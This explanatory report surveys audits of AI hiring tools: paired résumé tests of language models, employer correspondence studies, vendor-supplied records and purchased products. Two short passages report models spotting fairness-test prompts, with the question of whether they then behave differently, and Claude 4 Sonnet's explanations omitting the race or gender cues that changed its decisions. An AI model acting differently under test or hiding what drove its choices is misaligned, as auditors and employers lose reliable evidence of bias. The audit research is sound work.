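**Cryptographic proofs.** A company can commit to a model by publishing a code computed from its weights. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which lets anyone confirm, without seeing the weights, that the committed model produced the answer. Ordinary users' answers would need proofs tied to the same code, because proofs on the auditor's answers alone show only which model the auditor tested. The commitment would also have to cover the system prompt and filters, which can change the answers. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Olive Franzese and others that certifies fairness on the data a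 model receives in use, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to compute the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. A 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes zkLLM, a 2024 method that takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. At five minutes each, proofs for an audit of 780 queries would take 65 hours on one machine. A regulator might accept that, but a company could not do the same for millions of users. A 2025 method called TOPLOC greatly reduces the computing time, though it too requires the company's cooperation.

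The company could instead run the audited model on secure hardware, a protected part of a processor designed to prevent tampering. Godinot and colleagues point out that the auditor must then trust the processor's manufacturer, and that the need for special equipment limits where regulators could use this approach.

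## What have API audits of language models found about hiring?

Researchers who test language models as résumé screeners mostly find small gaps between groups, often of one to three percentage points, and disagree about which groups benefit. In a large 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, favoured white and male names, while newer models slightly favoured Black and female names or showed no clear gap. Researchers have found gaps of up to 12 points when they gave models realistic details about the employer.

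### How a paired résumé test works

Most of these audits are paired tests, in which the model scores, accepts or ranks copies of a résumé that differ only in the name or a similar signal. For example, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US job adverts, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name, such as Emily, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha. The model saw each candidate separately. The prompt told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

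| GPT-3.5's answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| "Yes" only for the white name | 953 |
| "Yes" only for the Black name | 443 |

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Of the 1,396 pairs with different answers, 953 went one way and 443 went the other. Chance would almost never produce so uneven a split if names made no difference, so the name changed some answers. The other 94% of pairs got the same answer both times.

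Human recruiters have shown a gap of similar size. Gao, Jiang and Yan modelled their test on a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. After adjustment for employer and occupation, applicants with Black names were 1.6 percentage points less likely to hear back than applicants with white names.

### Three audits from 2024

Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti published an early and widely read test for Bloomberg, which released the data as *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank eight nearly identical résumés, each with a name typical of a different combination of race and sex. They did this 1,000 times for each of four jobs, with new names and a new order each time. A model that ignored names would put each group first about 12.5% of the time. For a software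 engineering job, GPT put Black women first 11% of the time.

FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg as writing that GPT-3.5 would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination. The best-known benchmark, the four-fifths rule, is a poor guide here. With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, a model that ranked at random would fail it about two times in three, because some group would by chance come first less than four-fifths as often as another.

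In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Aline Lerner of interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews for engineers, tested whether chance could explain the figures. She found that GPT-3.5's choices for financial analysts and HR specialists were too uneven to be due to chance, but that its choices for the other two jobs, and all of GPT-4's, could have been. She concluded that Bloomberg's data contained no evidence of racial bias, but her own GPT-3.5 results do not support that conclusion. The HR result may mostly reflect sex, since GPT rarely ranked a man first for that job. For the financial analyst job, however, Bloomberg found that Black applicants were the least likely to be ranked first.

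In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three openly available embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can pick the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of a job advert. They added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10%. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. These percentages are shares of tests, not of individual comparisons between applicants.

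The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, a ratio chosen to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Using equally common names better isolates the effect of race, though the names in the main test are closer to what real applicants would face, since many Black applicants have rarer names.

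Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Anthropic's Claude, rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

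### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent audits also vary the employer, the type of answer and the applicant's age. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real IT résumés, with and without information about the company. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) had models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, with 121,600 requests per model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used 210 résumés to compare six kinds of answer, from pass-or-fail to ranking. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked models for a salary estimate.

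Vohra and Ravikiran tested the newest models in this group: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

| Audit | Models | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Jiang and Yan | GPT-3.5 | Say yes or no to one candidate | White names by 2.1 points, male names by 1.9 |
| Gao, Jiang and Yan | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 (12 for gender) | Same | Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points in nine models, no clear gap in four; female names by 0.2 to 5.8 points in ten, no clear gap in two |
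| Karvonen and Marks | Three commercial and four open models | Say yes or no, given details about the employer | Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points |
| Bone and colleagues | Ten open models | Choose one of two candidates | Younger applicants, after training that cut callbacks for older ones by 3.6 points |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models | Rate, accept or rank | No significant gap |
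| Roy and colleagues | Four models | Six kinds of answer | Little or no difference by name |
| Keita and colleagues | Five mostly older models | Estimate a salary | Male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% |

Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes, and again found little or no bias.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) studied a related question, how AI agents behave when they act for a person instead of judging one. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 invented personas that differed in race, gender identity or politics, and had each choose between two actions in an everyday situation. In 506 situations, the choices differed significantly between groups. The researchers then showed 500 people pairs drawn from 306 of these situations and asked which deserved review more urgently. One about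 a job interview ranked highest.

The 506 cases do not show how common such differences are, because Alexander and colleagues were looking for them and could replace a situation up to three times if it produced no significant difference. The audit also does not show how GPT-5.4 would screen résumés, because the model was not assessing any of the personas for a job.

### Are newer models different?

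Gao, Jiang and Yan found that, among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.6, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no clear gap. They used the same prompt and pairs for every model, so neither can explain why the models differed. They suggest that the cause is changes in post-training, when a developer teaches a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

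This explanation is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model in the test, and it did not favour white applicants in every study. Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated women and minority applicants higher, even when given only their résumés. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also asked about different jobs and asked for different kinds of answer, so release date cannot explain all the disagreement. Size may also matter. A small Llama model from Meta favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while a much larger one released four months later showed no clear gap.

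Bone and colleagues tested the effect of post-training more directly by running open models before and after it. Callbacks for older applicants fell in eight of the ten models, by an average of 3.6 points across all ten. They could also test intermediate versions of one family, Olmo, where the extra age bias came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in matching candidates' skills and experience to the job, so developers cannot simply leave it out. An audit that covered only race and gender would have missed the increase in age bias.

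### Scores, choices and rankings

Results may also depend on whether a model is asked to rate applicants, rank them or make a yes-or-no decision. Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring. On a scale of 1 to 5, their five models rated Black applicants 0.047 points above white ones, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Yes-or-no decisions favoured white applicants by 0.2 percentage points, and the rankings showed almost no gap. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore did not find the reversal, but they let the models declare ties, and forcing a strict ranking might give a different result.

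The order in which a model sees candidates can matter as much as their names. Suppose a model picks the first of two candidates 60% of the time, regardless of who they are. If the white candidate always comes first, the audit will show a 20-point racial gap caused entirely by order. Roy and colleagues found that order significantly changed which of two résumés a model selected. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first candidate listed gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any demographic gap they measured.

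Researchers can cancel this effect by putting each group first equally often. Bone and colleagues, for example, ran each comparison ten times in each order. But this corrects only the average, so an individual applicant can still lose because of their place in the list, even if the model treats every group alike.

Asking a model for a salary may reveal a bias that a yes-or-no question does not. In Keita and colleagues' audit, the models gave the male version the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and assigned role, while most newer models in Gao, Jiang and Yan's test favoured women for interviews. The two audits used different résumés and mostly different models, so the type of question may not explain the different results. Keita and colleagues also cite Sorokovikova and others (2025), who compared three tasks and found the most pronounced bias in salary negotiation advice.

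When an employer turns scores into decisions, the choice of cutoff can change who benefits. Gaebler and colleagues applied different cutoffs to GPT-3.5's scores for the original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants when a 5 was required, white applicants passed more often when a 4 was enough, and the groups were nearly equal when a 3 was enough. The estimates were imprecise and the real applicants differed in more than race, so these results do not show that the model reacted to race, but they do show that an audit of average scores may not predict the gap between groups in an employer's decisions.

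### What the prompt says about the job

Karvonen and Marks began with simple prompts that warned the model not to discriminate, and found almost no gap between the acceptance rates of Black and white candidates. They then kept the warnings and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white candidates when the company was Meta. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11.

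Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but it stayed about the same when they removed those phrases. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every clear gap they found favoured Black or female candidates, though its size depended on hard-to-predict combinations of details.

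Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the details indicating the candidate's race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer who checked only the explanations would have missed the bias.

The wording of a job advert can reverse the gap between white and non-white candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language gave non-white candidates an advantage in its tests, and language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. The tests stated each candidate's group outright, so the effect might be weaker when a model has to infer the group from a name.

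Rephrasing a prompt without adding information seems to matter less. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their prompt into another language and back. This changed much of the wording but changed the gaps only slightly. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases, and rewording at first seemed to shift the race gap by 0.32 points. But the Black and white candidates in that comparison had different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the shift almost disappeared.

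Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details, so their results do not contradict those of Karvonen and Marks. GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 might still show a gap if the prompts included a company's careers page.

Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran took their earlier requests, showed them to the models and asked what each was for. The models called a request a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when it had asked for a ranking of applications that were identical except for the names, but 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on the applications of varying quality. Audits that show a model several copies of one résumé, as Bloomberg's did, are easier to recognise as tests, though it is unclear whether that changes the results.

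### What a name signals

Besides race and sex, a name can suggest education, income and citizenship, as research cited by Keita and colleagues shows. First names also hint at age because they go in and out of fashion. If a model scores Lakisha below Emily, the cause may be the race or social class associated with the name, or how rarely the name appeared in the training data. Applicants called Lakisha are worse off in every case, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

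Researchers can reduce the problem by using many names. If an audit uses only a few, one unusual name can distort the result for its whole group. Vohra and Ravikiran used five full names for each combination of race and gender, and checked whether leaving out any one name changed the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group. Using many names averages out the peculiarities of each one, but it does not remove a difference in class between the groups as a whole.

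The signal of an applicant's group can also be too weak for a model to detect. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models they tested to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues ran a similar check on four models, with applications that also listed memberships and, for some groups, languages. The models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly, but they identified only 8% of the white versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. An audit may therefore find no gap because the model did not detect the signal, even if it would treat the groups differently when it did.

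Adding more signals of a candidate's group to a résumé makes the group clearer, but it also makes the cause of any difference in the model's output harder to identify. Keita and colleagues compared female and male versions of résumés with the same career and qualifications. The female version might be "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the male version "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Averaged over all 2,484 résumés, GPT-4o-mini in one role estimated pay $899 higher for the male version. But a "technical lead" may earn more than a "people manager" regardless of gender.

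To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and also made mixed versions, with a man's name and the female-coded description or the reverse. The total gap is then the sum of two parts:

total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of description

When prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, three of four models gave a higher salary when only the name, title and pronouns changed from female to male. Only one did when prompted to act as a senior HR expert trained in fairness. The male-coded description raised the salary in all eight cases. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, so the headline gap of 1.0% to 2.8% is not purely an effect of gender.

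Comparing groups only with each other can miss a bonus or penalty for having any name at all, because an effect that is the same for everyone leaves no gap between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with copies that have no name. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A version of Claude scored a well-qualified HR candidate higher with a male or female name than with none. If a model penalizes names, an employer who removed them from only some résumés would put the other applicants at a disadvantage.

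### Why removing names is not enough

Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teaching applications, as an employer might do to prevent bias, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. A simple statistical model they trained on the remaining text could still predict each applicant's race and gender quite accurately.

Some of the remaining clues are obvious, such as a graduation date, which Bone and colleagues used to signal approximate age. Others are in the choice of words. Wilson and Caliskan cite research showing that women's résumés more often contain words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contain "repaired" and "competed". Deleting every clue would also delete information that employers legitimately want.

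Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. Some listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. With the Meta information in the prompt, the open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, so this preference alone does not prove that the models reacted to race. But the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal activations along a direction associated with race, which they had found using unrelated examples. That makes race a more likely explanation. They could not have run this test through a closed API, which does not give access to internal activations.

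Name-swapping audits miss any bias that comes from clues other than names, so Gaebler and colleagues say they typically give a conservative measure of disparate impact.

### Does the model choose good candidates?

A well-designed paired test can prove that changing a name changed a particular model's answers, for the instructions and résumés tested. Both candidates in a pair have the same qualifications, so the test cannot show whether the model can identify a good candidate. For example, a program that accepted applicants at random would show no bias in any of these audits, even though it ignored their qualifications.

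Lerner had an unusual chance to check accuracy, because her company records how engineers perform in interviews. She had GPT-4 score the coding ability of several thousand of them from 1 to 10, based on their LinkedIn profiles. The model scored an engineer who had passed an interview above one who had not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also overestimated people from top universities and underestimated people without elite credentials. Lerner's company has a stake in this result, because it sells an alternative to judging engineers by their résumés. She tested a model from early 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones. The study also measured performance in interviews rather than on the job.

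Roy and colleagues used a different check that needs no job performance records. They wrote résumés with more or fewer of the qualifications a job required, and 15 experts reviewed whether the intended ranking made sense. The models' numerical scores generally distinguished stronger résumés from weaker ones better than their pass-or-fail answers did. This check shows whether a model can apply an employer's stated requirements, but not whether those requirements predict good work.

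Even an improvement in judgement can harm some applicants if many employers use similar models. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made their ten models agree with each other much more, probably because they all responded more to skills and college subjects. As a result, the share of candidates the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. That later share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age, mainly because of age. Someone rejected by one company can usually try another, but that helps less if the next company's model makes the same choice. How often this happens in practice depends on which models employers use and how vendors build them into products, which these audits did not test.

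## Why can outsiders not test a working résumé screener the same way?

Outsiders usually can't send résumés to a working screener and read the scores. Vendors sell that access to employers, and an applicant on an employer's website gets only an invitation or a rejection, sometimes weeks later, or no reply at all. Researchers have instead sent fictitious applications to real employers, which tests the whole hiring process, not just the software. A few have bought subscriptions to hiring products, which let them see scores but not how any employer uses them.

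### What happens to an application

Most large employers' screening systems start by parsing the résumé, sorting its text into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. If the software misreads a date, a continuous career may seem to have a gap. The application form may also include knockout questions, such as whether the applicant holds a required licence. A wrong answer disqualifies the applicant, however good the résumé is.

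Next, the vendor's model compares the applicant with the job. Two job applicants sued the vendor Eightfold in January 2026, and their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, quotes the company's descriptions of its model. According to those descriptions, a language model identifies similarities between the résumé and the job description, even when the job titles differ. The system then calculates features such as overlapping skills, seniority and resemblance to people who have done the job well. It combines them into a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, based on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes.

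That score applies to one job, and the same person can score differently for another. Some vendors also train a separate model for each client. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games instead of résumés, did this. It used at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as examples of good candidates and contrasted them with random profiles from its database.

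Employers then use the score to help choose applicants. Pymetrics counted any score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a recommendation, though some clients saw three colours or five tiers instead. A recruiter looks at some or all of the remaining applications, and someone chooses whom to interview. The Eightfold complaint alleges that employers often discard low-ranked applications before anyone reads them.

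| Step | What the applicant sees | What the employer sees | What only the vendor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The uploaded file | The extracted profile | How the parser works |
| Knockout questions | The questions | The answers and the rules | Usually nothing |
| Vendor's model | Nothing | A score, label or rank | The weights, the training data and sometimes the exact score |
| Cut-off | Nothing | The cut-off or tiers it uses | How cut-offs compare across clients |
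| Recruiter's screen | Nothing | Which applications the recruiter advanced | Usually nothing |
| Decision | An invitation, a rejection or silence | The outcome and perhaps the reasons | How outcomes compare across clients, if they report them |

### Why there is nothing to query

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the screener for one job has a ten-point gap in selection rates. Without pairing, that takes about 390 résumés per group, or 780 applications for a single vacancy, which the employer would probably notice. The auditor could spread the applications over hundreds of vacancies, but each vacancy might use a differently configured model.

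Each reply also contains little information. An applicant who scored 3.5 and one who scored 1 may get the same rejection letter, and either rejection could be due to a knockout question, the model, a recruiter or the job already being filled.

Vendors choose whom they sell to and may refuse an auditor who tries to become a customer. Their contracts may also restrict testing, as the terms of some API companies do. Even with an account, the auditor would have to invent a job and configure the screener for it, and would then be testing settings that no real employer uses.

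Invented applicants may also be unrealistic in ways that affect the score. According to the Eightfold complaint, the company adds information from public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. If so, a fictitious applicant with no online presence could score differently from a real person with the same résumé. Comparing two fictitious applicants might still be fair, but neither would be typical of real applicants.

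Real applicants can't see their scores either, and some have sued. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must face claims that its software unlawfully screened out applicants to other companies.

### Why a result for a general language model does not carry over

Researchers can easily test GPT or Claude, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) notes that vendors are building new tools with language models. But a screener built on a general model might not have the same biases as that model, for several reasons.

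The language model may be only one component of the screener. According to the complaint, the final score in Eightfold's system also depends on training with past hiring outcomes. If employers favoured one group in the past, that training could add a bias that the language model lacks. Other components could also weaken any bias in the language model.

Some vendors may send résumés straight to a commercial model, but outsiders would still not know what instructions go with them. Those instructions can affect the result. Karvonen and Marks found that just adding details about the employer increased a negligible racial gap to several points.

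The employer's cut-off can create a gap between groups that average scores do not reveal. Suppose a screener scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the average is 3 in both. Group B's scores are closer together, perhaps because the model was trained on few careers like theirs and gives most of them a score near 3.

| Score | Group A | Group B | A selected at this score or above | B selected at this score or above | Impact ratio |
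|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 5% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 35% | 25% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 65% | 75% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 85% | 95% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

An auditor who compared the average scores would find no gap. Yet three employers using the same software could get different results, depending on the score they require for an interview. An employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 3 would satisfy the four-fifths rule, with group A slightly behind. One that requires at least 4 would fail it, with group B behind, and one that requires a 5 would select three times as many people from group A as from group B.

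The applicant pool matters too, especially if an employer interviews a fixed number of people. An employer with 20 interview slots and the 200 applicants in the table would interview only those who scored 5. With 40 applicants and the same mix of scores, it would have to interview some who scored 3 to fill those slots. The gap between groups could change with the number of applicants, even if the model and the number of slots stayed the same.

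Finally, recruiters can overrule the software. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which employers with fewer applications shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of the ranking 18% to 31% of the time. For pymetrics's clients, which received an average of 2,404 applications per position, Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to a rejection. The same biased score would do more harm at these clients than at an employer whose staff read every résumé.

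An audit of a general model can give an employer good reason to ask its vendor for a test of the product, but it cannot replace that test.

### Fictitious applications to real employers

Outsiders' closest substitute is a correspondence study, because the applications go through the employer's actual process, including any software. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers waited a day or two between pairs to make employers less likely to notice, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

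Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other details, such as the applicant's education. (Gao, Jiang and Yan compared GPT-3.5 with a figure of 1.6 points, which also adjusts for employer and occupation.)

Applicants with white names therefore received about 9% more contacts. Two decades ago, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found a 50% difference, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). Kline and colleagues suggest that very large companies may be less biased. Applicants in their study also heard back nearly three times as often as those in the earlier one, so the same gap in percentage points would be a smaller percentage difference.

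Kline and colleagues also checked whether results varied by first name within each combination of race and sex. They found no significant differences, which suggests that employers reacted mainly to race and sex. If all the Black names gave employers the same impression of social class, the check could not have detected it.

The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one company at most. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

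This is strong evidence about what happens in actual use, which an API audit cannot provide. It does not show whether people or software caused the gap. Suppose software first passes some applications to a recruiter, who then contacts some of those applicants. Very different combinations would produce the contact rates in the study:

| Possible cause | Software passes, white / Black | Recruiter contacts, of those passed, white / Black | Contacted overall, white / Black |
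|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter only | 50% / 50% | 50% / 46% | 25% / 23% |
| Software only | 50% / 46% | 50% / 50% | 25% / 23% |
| Recruiter outweighs software that favours Black applicants | 50% / 55% | 50% / 42% | 25% / 23% |

Kline and colleagues looked for signs that software was responsible. Outside companies ran the hiring platforms of 83 of the 108 employers, and some also advertise automated screening. If their software caused much of the discrimination, racial gaps should have been much larger on some platforms than on others. The standard deviation of the racial gap was 0.6 points between platforms, compared with about 1.9 points between employers. The platform therefore explains about a tenth of the variance between employers. (The paper's figure is 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain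 the differences between employers.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the software could still be biased. If every platform's software reduced Black applicants' chances equally, comparing platforms would not reveal it. The comparison would also miss bias if a vendor's models favoured Black applicants at some clients and white applicants at others, and the differences averaged out. In addition, the company that hosts the application form may not be the one that scores the résumés.

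The study also avoided testing some of the software. Where employers required personality tests or other assessments, the researchers filled in answers that would let every applicant pass, so the study could not detect bias in how the software scored real people's answers. The researchers needed hiring websites that their own software could use, and they excluded some companies from later rounds because of new technical barriers. The study therefore provides little evidence about employers whose websites are hardest to automate. The experiment ended in 2021, before vendors had access to today's language models.

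### Is it acceptable to deceive employers?

Fictitious applications break two basic rules of research ethics, because the employers neither volunteer nor give informed consent. Zschirnt (2016), in *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing*, reviews the main defence, which is that the research has value to society and that asking permission would ruin it, because recruiters who knew about the test might behave differently. The British Sociological Association accepts covert research only when researchers cannot get the data another way. Zschirnt concludes that correspondence studies are ethical if researchers plan them carefully and carry them out responsibly.

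Fake applications also take up employers' time. In Kline and colleagues' study, employers tried to contact about 20,000 applicants who did not exist. Some real applicants may have waited longer for a reply or missed an interview as a result. Researchers can limit the harm by sending only a few applications to each job and declining invitations quickly. Eight extra applications are a small burden for an employer that receives hundreds, but a larger one for a small business.

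Fictitious applications could end up in a screener's training data if the vendor trains its models on past applications and their outcomes, as Eightfold says it does. A few thousand would hardly affect a model trained on tens of millions of records, but they might matter for one trained on a single employer's applicants.

Using false profiles can breach a job site's terms, although a US trial court has ruled that this alone is not a computer crime. Kline and colleagues note that US law has not settled whether organisations that send testers can sue over the discrimination they find. It is also unclear whether statistics from such a study would be enough to win a case, though they could help a regulator decide which companies to investigate.

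An employer could also cite a test that found no bias in its defence. But equal treatment of the fictitious applicants would not rule out bias later in the hiring process, or against people with other qualifications.

### Testing products that researchers could buy

Outsiders have managed to test a few hiring products directly. In 2018, Le Chen and others examined how gender affected candidates' rankings in three résumé search engines. The journalist Hilke Schellmann tested automated phone-interview software, which gave scores for competence in English even when the candidate answered only in German or Chinese.

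Schellmann also took part in a larger audit, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022). The audit tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict an applicant's personality from a résumé or a social media profile. Both score traits such as dominance and steadiness, based on the DiSC personality model. The company behind DiSC does not recommend it for screening applicants.

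The team bought subscriptions for about $3,000 and recruited 94 graduate students at New York University, most of whom supplied a résumé and a LinkedIn profile. They did not need to know the students' true personalities, because a tool that measures personality should give the same person similar scores whether the résumé is a PDF or plain text. They scored different versions of each student's information and calculated how closely the resulting rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that two versions rank everyone in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The usual minimum for a test used to help make decisions about individuals is 0.90.

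| Product | Versions compared | Correlations across DiSC and other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Résumé as PDF and as plain text | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Crystal | Résumé and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Humantic AI | Résumé as PDF and as Word file | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Humantic AI | Résumé with and without a LinkedIn link | 0.08 to 0.69 |

Changing the file format roughly doubled some students' steadiness scores in Crystal and halved others'. The last comparison in the table is less well controlled, because the team scored the two sets of résumés about four months apart. But Humantic AI's scores for identical résumés hardly changed over 31 days, so the link probably caused much of the difference.

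Further tests showed that a LinkedIn link might matter so much because Humantic AI permanently connected it to the email address on the same résumé. When the researchers then submitted a file that was blank except for that email address, it received the same personality scores. An earlier query can therefore change the answer to a later one, which is a serious problem for any audit that sends several versions of one résumé. The team had to remove names and contact details from the résumés to prevent this.

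Humantic AI noticed the audit within a week and offered to collaborate. Rhea and colleagues declined to stay independent, which meant giving up a chance to see the company's data and model. They had no reason to think the company changed its product in response, but could not rule it out.

The audit gives good evidence that the versions sold in 2020 and 2021 were too unstable for decisions about individual applicants. It does not show whether they were biased, because instability can harm every group equally and even stable scores can favour one group. The sample was also far too small to compare Black and white applicants, since only about 3% of the students were Black.

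Both products can rank applicants by how well they match an employer's ideal candidate, but Rhea and colleagues left these match scores out because they did not know how employers define that ideal or where they set the cut-off. This was the main problem, and a larger sample would not have solved it. The researchers could have invented an ideal candidate and swapped the names on the résumés, but the result would have applied only to their invented job. They recommend assessing adverse impact separately for each employer, which requires records that a subscription does not provide.

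## What did a hiring vendor's own records show?

Pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants with online games, gave researchers four years of its records. The results passed the four-fifths rule when the researchers combined all its clients' jobs, but about one in ten jobs showed adverse impact against Black applicants when analyzed separately. Bommasani and colleagues published this analysis in May 2026. It covers 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

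### What the company handed over

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days. On average, its models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

The researchers could analyse real outcomes because they received the game results, score, recommendation, employer and position for each application, and the applicant's race and gender if the applicant had stated them.

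The paper reprints the agreement with pymetrics. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could demand the removal of confidential information, but it could not edit, restrict or veto the research. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper mention its efforts. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the university would have had to stop using the data, so pymetrics could have cut the study short before it was finished.

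### Results for each position

A position counted as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference from the most selected group was statistically significant. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. That left 772 positions in the analysis of Black applicants and 883 in the analysis of Asian applicants.

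| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled rate divided by the white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions analysed | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
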